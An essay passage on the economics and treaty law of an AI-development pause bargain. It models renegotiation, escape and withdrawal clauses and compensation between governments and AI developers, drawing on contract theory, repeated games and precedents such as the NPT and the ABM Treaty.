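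In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should keep as many options open as they can for dealing with transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They think it might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but hire experts, gather information and give themselves flexible legal powers. They would spend almost without limit on this, and think that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth its cost. Otherwise, they warn, an unprepared government will suddenly see what is coming and regulate harshly or incompetently.

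They call an international ban on frontier development a bad idea, along with a moratorium on building data centers, and they might well reject the first half of the one-time bargain, the pause. But their reasoning also counts against the second half, the promise of no further pauses. They object to rules written in advance partly because they think governments are terrible at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The promise also relies on a prediction, which has to hold for every AI system anybody builds after the restart.

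Developers can answer that an option held over them is itself a burden. Winter and Bullock write that their policies would put only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for a staff of government experts or a duty to report test results, but less so for a standing power to halt training. In the example, a government that used this power whatever the news would gain 17.5 on average, and the developers would lose 30. If Grossman and Hart are right, the power can do harm even when the government doesn't use it, as it did when the developer left its data center unbuilt for fear of a halt that would never have happened.

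It is unclear how much the threat deters real developers. Less than three months after Anthropic got its models back, Amodei published his call for pacing, and his main rivals backed it. They do not seem to have been scared into leaving the business. But they wanted limits that would also bind their rivals, and the investors most likely to be deterred do not run frontier laboratories.

The objection is also much weaker against a narrow option than a broad one. On average, the government gains 3.5 from having the power to order a second pause in calm times, while the developers lose 21. For disputed dangers, the government gains 4 and the developers lose 6. For grave dangers, the government gains 10 and the developers lose 3. Both sides could therefore gain from a promise that rules out a second pause in the first two cases and allows it in the third, perhaps through an escape clause.

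They would still have to tell a grave danger from a disputed one, and the June episode showed that a company and a government may disagree. A government without its own experts would have to rely on the developers' account of how serious the danger was. Even a government that hopes never to order another pause therefore has a good reason to build the institutions that Winter and Bullock want.

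## Renegotiation when a new danger appears

Suppose the government cannot break its promise at all, and a grave danger appears after the restart. In the main example, a second pause is now worth 100 to the government and would cost the developers 30. The government can't order a pause, but it can offer to buy one, and both sides gain at any price between 30 and 100. If they split the gain of 70 equally, the price is 65, and each side is 35 better off than without the pause.

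At signing, the probability of a grave danger is 0.1. The government therefore expects 25 + 0.1 × (100 − 65) = 28.5 from the bargain, and the developers expect −10 + 0.1 × (65 − 30) = −6.5.

If the danger is disputed, the government would pay at most 20 and the developers would want at least 30, so they make no deal. In calm times, the government would pay at most 5. The promise works as a right that the developers own and the government can buy back. Hart and Moore treated the parties' inability to rule out renegotiation as a weakness of contracts, but here renegotiation recovers the whole option value of 7 that a strictly kept promise would lose.

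Under the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and at no cost reach the same decision whoever holds the right to make it at the start. Who holds that right affects only who pays. If the government had made no promise, the developers would pay it 17.5 in calm times and 25 over a disputed danger to be left alone, and they would still have to pause for a grave danger. Their expected payoff would be −30.25, so they would refuse to sign.

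| After the restart | Government expects | Developers expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, with talks | 52.25 | −30.25 | 22 |
| Unbreakable promise, no talks | 25 | −10 | 15 |
| Unbreakable promise, with talks | 28.5 | −6.5 | 22 |
| Breach penalty of 25, no talks | 32.5 | −13 | 19.5 |
| Breach penalty of 25, with talks | 33.75 | −11.75 | 22 |

The price of 65 depends on the promise being unbreakable. If breaking it carries a penalty of 25, the government can threaten to order the pause anyway, so it would pay at most 25 for the developers' consent. The developers would lose 30 either way, so they would accept anything above zero. An equal split gives a price of 12.5. The government therefore has to pay more to be released from a promise that is harder to break.

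An unbreakable promise also leaves the developers 35 ahead when a grave danger appears, so safety research that halves its probability from 0.1 to 0.05 costs them 0.05 × 35 = 1.75. The same research was worth 1.5 to them when the government could break the promise for good cause and offered no payment. Under the unbreakable promise, they would no longer want to hide a grave danger, but they might exaggerate one. Voters might also not understand why the government was paying AI companies not to do something that could kill people. The lower price of 12.5 avoids the worst of these problems, since the developers still lose 17.5 when a grave danger appears.

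### Why the two sides might not agree

Talks take time, and delay can reduce the gain from a new deal. Suppose a second pause is worth 10 less to the government with each month of delay, because the dangerous system gets closer to completion. The gain left to share falls from 70 to 40 after three months and to nothing after seven. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic settled their dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in less than three weeks, but Anthropic had switched the models off in the meantime. Under an unbreakable promise, the developers could instead keep training while they negotiated.

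The number of developers also matters. Suppose there are five, each would lose 6 by pausing, and the pause is worthless unless they all stop. Each knows that it can block the deal by refusing. If each asks for 25, the total is 125 and the government rejects the deal, although 30 would have covered all their losses.

Some of the people affected by a pause have no part in the negotiation. Suppose the danger is disputed, and a pause would be worth another 15 to people in other countries. Its total value would then be 35, more than the 30 it costs, but the government won't pay for benefits abroad, and people there have no easy way to contribute, so there is no pause. The two sides could also agree to a pause that leaves everyone together worse off. If a pause for a grave danger would cost chip makers and the developers' customers 80, the two sides would still agree to it, at a net loss of 10.

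The two sides can disagree about the danger and still reach a deal, because developers who think the government is panicking over nothing will sell it a pause for more than 30. But uncertainty about how much the other side would accept can prevent a deal. If a pause is worth 50 to the government but the developers believe it is worth 100, they may hold out for 65. The government will refuse, and it can't easily prove that it isn't bluffing. The developers have the same problem if they say, truthfully, that a halt would ruin them.

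### When the payment is wasteful

This assumes that the government can pay in cash and that the developers receive everything it pays. Governments rarely compensate each other that way. When one breaks a trade commitment, the other usually collects damages by raising tariffs, which also hurts its own consumers.

*Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger, 2015) studies how to write a treaty when compensation is this inefficient. In its model, an importing country chooses between free trade and protection, and protection harms an exporting country. Both countries later learn how much they would jointly gain from free trade, but they can't prove it to a court. Their contract can use a property rule, which gives one side a right that it can lose only by consent, or a liability rule, which lets the importer protect its industry if it pays damages.

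The choice between a property rule and a liability rule depends mainly on uncertainty. If the countries are fairly sure that free trade will be best, a property rule is better, because it nearly always gives the right result without any payment. A liability rule is better if protection might be far better or far worse than free trade, since the importer can then adjust without asking, as long as it pays damages. In a longer working-paper version, Maggi and Staiger (2011) add that these damages should be less than full compensation, because paying them wastes resources.

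The no-further-pause promise is a property rule. In the main example, whether a second pause is worthwhile depends entirely on the news, and real governments know even less about what AI will do. By Maggi and Staiger's reasoning, such wide uncertainty favors an escape clause that lets the government pause again for a price fixed in advance. Their model also treats trade policy as a yes-or-no choice, which fits a pause better than a tariff.

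Lawyers and economists usually recommend liability rules when talks are slow or costly, because the parties may fail to transfer a property right that is in the wrong hands. Maggi and Staiger find that property rules are better in such cases if compensation is wasteful. In their model, talks under a liability rule always lead to more trade, with the exporter paying the importer not to use its option to protect, while an optimal property rule leaves nothing to renegotiate. So the usual advice probably holds in the domestic version, where the government can pay cash. Between the United States and China, wide uncertainty favors a buy-out, but costly talks count against it.

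Waste can also prevent the government from buying back a right that it otherwise could. If the government has to spend 2 for every 1 that reaches the developers, a pause for a grave danger costs it at least 60, and a deal is still possible. If more than 70% of each payment is lost, the developers can't get the 30 they need even if the government spends the full 100, so there is no second pause.

### Who prepares for the next pause

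People who expect to renegotiate change what they do beforehand, as in Grossman and Hart's model. The economist Bård Harstad has studied this in climate agreements, using models published in 2012 and 2016. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) presents simpler versions of them. In these models, countries choose how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. Treaties cap emissions but, like the Kyoto Protocol, let each country decide how much to invest.

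A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply. At the next round of talks, countries that have built none say that cuts would be expensive for them, and the well-prepared country ends up with the lower cap. Countries invest less because they foresee this, and because they expect the treaty to deal with much of the climate problem. If each treaty is short, investment can fall so far that the countries would have been better off with no treaties. But once they have decided how much to invest, they still gain by negotiating, so they can't easily avoid this outcome.

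Developers can prepare for a pause much as countries prepare for emission cuts. They might keep more cash, borrow less or find more ways to earn money from existing models. Suppose this reduces the cost of a second pause from 30 to 20. If a grave danger appears, the price they receive for pausing falls from 65 to 60, so they keep only half of the 10 they save. On average, preparing is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to them but 1 to the two sides together. If preparing costs 0.8, they won't do it.

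Harstad's remedy is to change what happens if the talks fail. The old caps stay in force until the countries agree on new ones, and they are stricter than anyone will eventually want. A country that has invested can tolerate these caps, so it has a stronger bargaining position than one that hasn't invested and badly needs a new deal. In the end, the countries relax the caps together. In the model, this procedure produces the best possible outcome, even though to an outsider the countries seem to keep promising large cuts and then backing down. According to a University of Oslo article, Harstad recommends trade agreements as an example because they don't expire but can be renegotiated.

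A no-further-pause promise does the opposite. If talks fail, development continues, which suits whoever is least prepared to stop. If the government instead kept the right to pause and the developers had to buy their way out, the same preparations would be worth 5.5 to the developers on average, because prepared developers would pay less to avoid a pause in calm times too. The preparations are worth only 1 to both sides, so this strict fallback would make the developers prepare too much. A fallback somewhere between the strict one and the no-pause promise would give them the right incentive.

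Harstad also asks how long a commitment should last. A longer one postpones the next round of talks and the drop in investment that precedes it. But nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now, and the commitment should be shorter when that uncertainty is greater. The Kyoto Protocol's commitment periods lasted five and eight years, and countries update their Paris Agreement pledges every five years. A promise never to pause again has no end date, and Amodei expects the dangers of AI to change greatly within a year.

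Investment can also weaken an agreement by making it more tempting to cheat. A country that owns a lot of what Harstad calls "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, gains more by breaking its emission cap. A treaty that has to enforce itself may therefore need to limit such equipment as well as emissions. The data centers that countries keep building in Gan's model likewise make it more tempting to break an AI pause.

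### Punishments that both sides would call off

Rival states have to enforce both the first pause and the promise by threatening each other, but perhaps neither would want to carry out its threat.

Suppose two states play the same game repeatedly, with payoffs that are again invented. In each round, both get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A payoff in the next round is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction, called the discount factor, is low if governments are impatient or if there may not be a next round.

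The simplest threat is to race forever once anybody cheats. Cheating then pays 5 once and 1 in every later round, so both states keep pausing if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. The trouble comes after somebody has cheated. Both states now face 1 a round forever, when they could have 3 by forgiving and starting again. One of them will suggest it, and the other has every reason to accept. If they both know this in advance, the threat deters nobody.

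Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, worked out which threats survive this objection. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions, which cover every point the game could reach under it, including those after somebody has cheated. First, neither side can ever gain by departing from the agreement alone. Second, no point gives both sides better prospects than another point does. A threat to race forever fails the second condition, because both sides prefer the prospect of pausing together.

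A different punishment survives renegotiation. The state that cheated must pause alone for one round while the other races, and then both pause again. The cheat gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 5. The victim won't agree to call off the punishment, since it would get only 3 by forgiving. Over the two rounds that matter, a state gets 3 + 3δ from pausing and 5 + 0 from cheating, so it pauses if δ is at least 2/3. A state that has cheated must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it races instead, it gets 1 now but has to serve the punishment a round later, so it accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, which holds whenever δ is at least 2/3.

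This takes more patience than the threat to race forever, because one bad round hurts less than endless bad rounds. Two rounds of punishment would work with a δ of about 0.58. Farrell and Maskin prove that in a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game used here, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves both better off than they could guarantee for themselves. (Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in their proof of the general theorem but showed that the theorem holds.)

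Cooperation is harder to sustain in some other games. If two firms that compete on price want to share monopoly profits, each must get at least almost a third of them. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that the other firm can't punish it hard enough without giving up some of its own profits, so the other firm would rather forgive it. This suggests that a pause may not hold if it benefits one country much more than the other.

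Weak renegotiation-proofness is also a low bar. It compares only the prospects within one agreement, but both sides might prefer to switch to a different agreement. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also rules out any prospect that is worse for both sides than some other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. In some games, no agreement meets that standard.

If one state cheats during an AI pause, a later pause by that state alone would both punish it and let its rival catch up. But a one-time bargain has no later round in which to impose this punishment, and the promise of no further pauses forbids it. The two states could agree that the promise protects only a state that kept the first pause. Even then, the punishment would come too late if the cheating state's lead was already decisive.

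### When a third country matters

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extended this reasoning to many countries, with environmental treaties in mind. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets −c + dz, and each of the others gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, d is what a cooperating country gains from each country that cooperates, and b is what a country that stays out gains from each.

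If one country cheats, it makes amends by cooperating alone for a while, as in the game above, and each of the others gets b. If they forgave the cheat at once, all N countries would cooperate and each would get −c + dN. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, so the treaty can hold only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Two countries always meet this condition, but three may not. If b and d equal 3 and c equals 4, each of three cooperating countries would gain 5. But punishing a cheat would leave the other two with 3 each, so they would forgive the cheat and the treaty would fail. If b and d equal 1 and c equals 149, a treaty among 150 countries can hold, although each gains only 1 at a cost of 149.

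Countries cooperate most widely when they have little to gain from it, because when they have a lot to gain, punishing a cheat means giving up too much. Barrett applies this to the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country has joined. Banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer brought such large benefits, at such low cost, that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The treaty's main tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside it, which it did partly through trade sanctions.

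If an AI danger is so obvious that every government would halt its own developers whatever the others did, a second pause would be easy to agree on and the treaty would add little. The treaty is most needed when each government would like the others to deal with the danger, and in that case Barrett's condition is hard to meet. The theory is somewhat reassuring as long as only the United States and China matter, but less so once a third country can build frontier systems.

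Barrett also asked what would change if countries always kept the treaties they signed. If b equals d, full cooperation is possible among exactly as many countries as before, because a country that would have cheated can stay out instead. Better inspections would not solve this problem, but asking for less might help. In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) relaxed the demand for collective rationality somewhat and found that countries often do better with a treaty that all of them will join, even if each does less under it. That is a reason to prefer something like Amodei's slowdown to a complete halt that only a few countries would accept.

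Battaglini and Harstad (2012), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, are more optimistic. In the standard model, at most three countries sign. They then let the signers choose how long the treaty lasts, but the treaty doesn't cover investment. If every country that was expected to join does, the members sign a long treaty. If one stays out, they sign a short treaty and hope that it will join next time. The short treaty brings back the investment problem and makes everyone worse off, including the country that stayed out. Countries join to avoid this, so many more than three may sign.

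A pause coalition could try the same tactic by offering a long, stable agreement only if every country with a frontier developer signs. This works only if the members would really prefer a short agreement when a country refuses, and if they can wait for the next round of negotiations. A one-time bargain has no next round, so it removes the reason to join.

### Before anyone knows who is ahead

One way to avoid hard bargaining later is to agree on terms while both sides are still unsure who will need what. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, analyzed the most extreme case in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper examines whether the United States and China should agree to share future resources before either knows who would otherwise win them all.

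In its example, the winner of an AI race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each country cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Between them, they would need 200 units to give up the race, which leaves 9,800 to share. If p is the American chance of winning, the surplus is

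10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as each had at least about an 8% chance of winning. As news comes in, the odds might move back toward even, but whatever the odds are today, the surplus shrinks on average, because it falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move back. The weaker side therefore has the most reason to settle early, and it can offer the stronger side a larger share to get an early deal.

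The argument weighs against waiting to negotiate a second pause until it is needed. A pause may well become urgent because one country's laboratory has built something far more powerful than anyone expected. That country then knows it is ahead and has much less reason to bargain than it had a year earlier. Forethought notes that a deal that expires and reopens has the same weakness. The stronger side will demand better terms at the next round, and if both sides expect this, they may race to become stronger.

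Early agreements have their own problems. The country that pulls ahead may ignore the deal. Forethought considers several remedies, such as having countries grow in step so that no single breach is decisive, or building a joint enforcement agency run by AI systems. It is fairly unsure whether any would work. The parties may also agree to something foolish because they still understand so little. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 dealt with this by providing for a review after 30 years.

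Forethought also suggests that the parties could let an impartial judge, perhaps an AI system, void a deal that was unwise given what they could have known when they signed it. The judge would have to distinguish bad judgment from bad luck. In the main example, a government that meets a grave danger has only had bad luck, because it knew of the one-in-ten chance when it signed, so the clause would not release it from its promise. The clause might release a government that had been talked into believing the chance was one in a thousand.

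The example leaves out the possibility that nobody wins the race, and including it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the United States is 99% sure of winning, but there is a 50% chance that the winner loses control of its AI and ends up with 1 unit, like the loser. Without that danger, the race is worth about 9,120 guaranteed units to the United States. With it, the race is worth a little under 100, and China would settle for almost nothing. A deal that removed the danger would bring the surplus back above 9,800, more than it was at even odds.

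This helps only if the leading country believes in the danger. A skeptical one would want more than 9,000 of the 10,000 units, and its rival might have no way to guarantee that share. In the domestic version, skeptical developers would still sell the government a pause.

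## Withdrawal and escape clauses

The two sides can agree on a way out when they sign, instead of waiting to bargain when a new danger appears. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the agreement, usually after giving notice. An escape clause lets it suspend an obligation in stated circumstances while the agreement stays in force. A government that withdrew from a pause bargain would be permanently free of its no-further-pause promise. One that used an escape clause would order a second pause, after which the promise would apply again.

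A way out makes a promise harder to believe, but governments put one in nearly every treaty. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements signed between 1925 and 2004, which the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70% of them have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date.

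Countries seldom withdraw from multilateral treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had any withdrawals. Withdrawals still averaged about one every ten days from 1975 on, though some were routine, such as leaving an old labor convention when joining its replacement. The count also omits treaties between two countries, which is what a deal between the United States and China would be. Withdrawals from these treaties are much more numerous, and a single one ends the treaty.

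Helfer describes a trade-off for negotiators. An easy exit persuades more countries to sign and lets them promise more, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But countries that expect their partners to leave have less reason to spend money on complying. In a pause bargain, developers would hesitate to build data centers if they saw that the government could easily leave.

Some treaties make leaving slow. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no country could give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and the notice took another year to take effect (Huikuri 2023). President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. It rejoined three months later.

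The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect investments made before a country's withdrawal for 20 years afterward. A no-further-pause promise could include a similar clause, so that a government that withdrew would still owe compensation for halting training at data centers built while the promise was in force. Twenty years of protection would make withdrawal nearly pointless. Because AI chips become outdated much faster than power plants, five years might be enough to reassure most investors.

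### A promise with an end date

The parties can also let the whole agreement expire. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) models two states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them and can find out only by trying it. They can sign one long agreement, or a short one followed by new talks. The more uncertain they are, the more a short agreement appeals to them. Noise makes it less appealing, because when many other things affect the results, the states learn little from the first agreement and new talks are less worth the effort.

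Nobody knows what a second AI pause will be worth, which favors a short promise. But if nothing terrible happened in the two years after the restart, it would be hard to say whether the safety research had worked, the danger had been exaggerated, or everybody had been lucky.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested the theory on a random sample of economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements. End dates were more common where uncertainty was greater and the states were more averse to risk, and less common where a limited duration had greater drawbacks. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones have an end date.

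An end date can make a promise easier to believe. When coffee exporters negotiated quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow much more coffee. Koremenos argues that a permanent division would probably have been impossible, but that every country could accept one lasting only a few years. The members cooperated for decades through a series of temporary agreements, changing the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

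The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 (European Leadership Network, *When the cornerstone cracks*). By then they had learned how it worked in practice. For example, some had feared that it would obstruct European integration, but it had not. The German research institute SWP (2026) still judges the treaty resilient after three consecutive review conferences ended without consensus.

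A government could similarly promise developers no second pause for five years instead of forever. In the running example, once the promise expired, the government would lose nothing by ordering a pause and would do so whatever the news. So even if the promise were unbreakable until then, the developers would sign only if the news had less than a one-in-six chance of arriving after the expiry date. But a company that expects a data center to pay for itself in four years may not care much about a pause in year six. The end date also creates a next round, which a one-time bargain lacks, and this gives the government a reason to keep its word until then.

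### When the treaty has no exit

If a treaty has no rules on leaving, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies them. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles that do so. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Three articles matter most for a pause bargain:

- Article 54 lets a party leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
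- Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. If it may leave, it must give at least twelve months' notice.
- Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A party may leave only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

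Suppose the United States and China promised never to force a second pause on each other and included no withdrawal clause. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, either could still negotiate the other's consent to leave. It would have trouble citing a new danger under Article 62, which covers unforeseen changes of circumstances, because both countries would have known when they signed that new dangers might appear. Finke thinks a more likely ground would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Even that might fail if the negotiators had discussed the possibility, as they surely would.

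The leading case on changed circumstances concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary came to fear damage to drinking water and wetlands, suspended work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992. It argued that politics, the project's economics and environmental science had all changed. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment. It held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had terms for taking such knowledge into account. The court wanted to keep treaties stable, so it would accept a plea of changed circumstances only in exceptional cases.

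Hungary also pleaded necessity, arguing that it had to stop work to avert a grave and imminent peril. The court agreed that protecting a country's natural environment could justify such a plea, but found that the dangers were still too uncertain in 1989. Even a successful plea would have excused Hungary only while the necessity lasted, and Hungary accepted that it would still have owed its partner compensation. On this reasoning, a proven grave danger from AI might excuse a second pause, but a disputed one would not. The necessity plea would then work much like an escape clause that requires compensation.

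Leaving out a withdrawal clause does not always keep a country in a treaty. The UN Charter has none, but Indonesia left in 1965 anyway. It returned the following year, and everybody agreed to treat its departure as a temporary absence. Helfer finds the same pattern in several other organizations and suggests that banning exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

### Supreme interests

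Arms control treaties usually let a country withdraw under a stated condition. The NPT text quoted in ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* allows withdrawal on three months' notice if a country "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The country itself judges whether this condition is met, though it must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what the events are.

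The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles, had a similar clause with six months' notice. President George W. Bush used it in December 2001. According to Finke, Bush cited the end of the Soviet Union and the need to defend Americans against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. No such attack had taken place. Russia disagreed with the decision but had no way under the treaty to challenge it. The day after the United States left the treaty in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never taken effect.

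North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended that notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier and would therefore be out the next day. Many other members, including the United States, have never accepted this claim. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute over notice by restarting the notice period whenever a country revives an old notice.

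The ABM case is more troubling for a no-further-pause promise because the United States followed the rules. A government could describe any danger that made it want a second pause as a threat to its supreme interests. A promise with this clause would require the government only to explain itself and wait a few months before withdrawing.

A notice period would also do little for developers in the running example. Suppose each month of delay reduces a second pause's value to the government by a tenth of what an immediate pause would be worth. After four months' notice, the pause is still worth 3 if everything is calm, 12 if the danger is disputed and 60 if it is grave, so the government withdraws in all three cases. The developers sign only if the notice cuts their loss from 30 to less than 5. The government could also give notice the day after the restart, before any news had arrived, so that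 it would already have the power to pause again when it wanted to.

### Why four months

During the first pause, the notice period matters for a different reason, because a country that withdraws can restart its own AI development. Finke proposes four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement that has been far behind gets enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data center for them. The members need to be free of the agreement before that country catches up. Developers plan to take at least 12 months to build a one-gigawatt data center, but Finke uses the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months.

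Finke's four-month notice period is short by the standards of other treaties. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties, of which 60% had an exit clause. The usual notice was six or twelve months, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Finke puts four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods Koremenos and Nau found. Koremenos and Nau also found that notice tends to be longer where members are tempted to cheat, and that the waiting period before anyone may leave tends to be longer where governments may later want to drop their promises. A pause bargain has both problems, which suggests that it needs more than four months' notice and a waiting period.

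The four months are also uncertain. The outsider would have to train its model after finishing the building, which would give members more time, but it might put the chips in a building it already had, which would give them less. Finke assumes that members can't predict or prevent such a buildup, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

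Finke's calculation is about outsiders, but members also need protection from each other. If the United States gave notice, China would want enough time to prepare its own restart. Four months' notice would be ample if a restart takes two months, as in one version of Gan's model, and the two countries could then resume on the same day. This is an advantage over a secret breach, which uses up the response window before the other side notices. But a notice requirement doesn't protect against a country that begins training in secret to get a head start and announces its withdrawal later.

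A state can also give notice of withdrawal as a bargaining move. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines had to pay after accidents. It got the changes it wanted and canceled the notice before the withdrawal took effect. The same tactic would be more dangerous in an AI pause, because a rival that received notice would start preparing to train and might not stop if the notice turned out to be a bluff.

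### Who judges an emergency

An escape clause in the no-further-pause promise lets the government respond to a grave danger without giving up the whole bargain. But if the government alone decides whether a danger is grave, it can invoke the clause at any time without breaking its promise or incurring the breach penalty. In the running example, the government gains from a second pause even in calm times, so it always invokes the clause. The developers therefore expect a payoff of −40 and refuse to sign.

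A perfect outside judge would solve this by allowing the government to order a second pause only for a grave danger. The developers would then expect −13 and sign. The government would expect 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 35, which is 2.5 more than when it had to break its promise and suffer a penalty of 25. But the government would still need to face a penalty of more than 20 for ignoring the judge, or it would order a pause over a disputed danger without permission.

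A judge who can't tell a disputed danger from a grave one, and allows a pause for both, leaves the developers at −19, and they refuse. If the judge mistakes a disputed danger for a grave one with probability q, they expect

−10 − (0.1 + 0.2q) × 30 = −13 − 6q

so they sign if q is less than a third. This is not an easy standard to meet, since by definition these are cases in which experts disagree. A judge who makes the opposite mistake, and misses a grave danger, costs the developers nothing but could cost the public a great deal.

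Another difficulty is that review can be slow. In 2002, the United States put emergency tariffs on imported steel. Other countries challenged them before the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won, but the tariffs lasted about twenty months, which would be a long time for developers to wait for a ruling that a pause was unjustified. Requiring the government to get the judge's permission first would protect developers better, but the dangerous training would continue during the hearing. As a compromise, the government could order a halt of, say, 30 days on its own authority and need the judge's approval for anything longer.

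Human rights treaties show the risk of relying on explanations alone. Many let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency if it reports the suspension. Helfer describes a study by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss of suspensions between 1976 and 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses. They mostly reported how long the suspension would last and which rights it affected. Authoritarian governments that used the clauses tended to give less information and keep suspensions in place for years. Neumayer found that autocracies also violated rights more during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. An escape clause that required only a public explanation would similarly restrain Washington, which answers to courts and voters, more than Beijing.

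### Overriding a rule at a cost

If nobody can judge the danger reliably, the parties can attach a heavy penalty to using the escape clause and let the government decide whether to use it anyway. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) analyzes a version of this. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise employment. People expect this, so society gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker may respond too little to a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker but incurs a fixed penalty if it does.

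The best penalty for overruling the banker is above zero but not prohibitive. In ordinary times, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts independently. After a severe shock, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs the penalty.

A pause bargain could have an independent board that normally refuses requests for a second pause. Suppose overruling the board lowers the government's payoff by 25. The government would then overrule it over a grave danger, but not in calm times or over a disputed danger. A board that knows this will allow the pause itself when the danger is grave. The government gets 35 and the developers get −13, the same as with a perfect judge, and the government never loses the 25. A board that favored the developers might allow only three-quarters of the pause. If the value of a pause is proportional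 to its length, the shorter pause is worth 75 to the government, the same as a full pause obtained by overruling the board. Either board needs to know only how badly the government wants to stop AI, not how dangerous AI is, so officials would try to look more alarmed than they were.

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two countries that have promised each other low trade barriers. In each period, an unpredictable political shock may make a government want to protect its industries. The government can keep its promise, break it, or pay a price k to suspend it for one period and then return to it. It pays if protection is worth more to it than k, and otherwise keeps its promise.

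The price has to hurt. If it is too low, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. But above some limit K, a government under enough pressure prefers to break the agreement outright. If V is what a country expects in each later period while the agreement lasts, N is what it expects after a collapse, and δ is again the discount factor, the limit is

K = δ(V − N) / (1 − δ)

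The government will pay voluntarily as long as k is below K, because it would lose more if the other country stopped cooperating. An international body only has to check whether the government paid and tell the other countries. In a one-time bargain, there is no later cooperation to lose, so the deal itself gives the government no reason to pay any price. The government will pay only if it faces a breach penalty from outside the deal, and only up to the size of that penalty.

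### What the price should be

Suppose the government may order a second pause at any time by paying the developers 30, which is what the pause costs them. The government pays only if the danger is grave, because otherwise a pause is worth less than 30 to it. It expects 25 + 0.1 × (100 − 30) = 32, and the developers expect −10, because the payment covers their loss from a second pause. Nobody has to judge the danger, and the two sides together get 22, the most they can get in this example.

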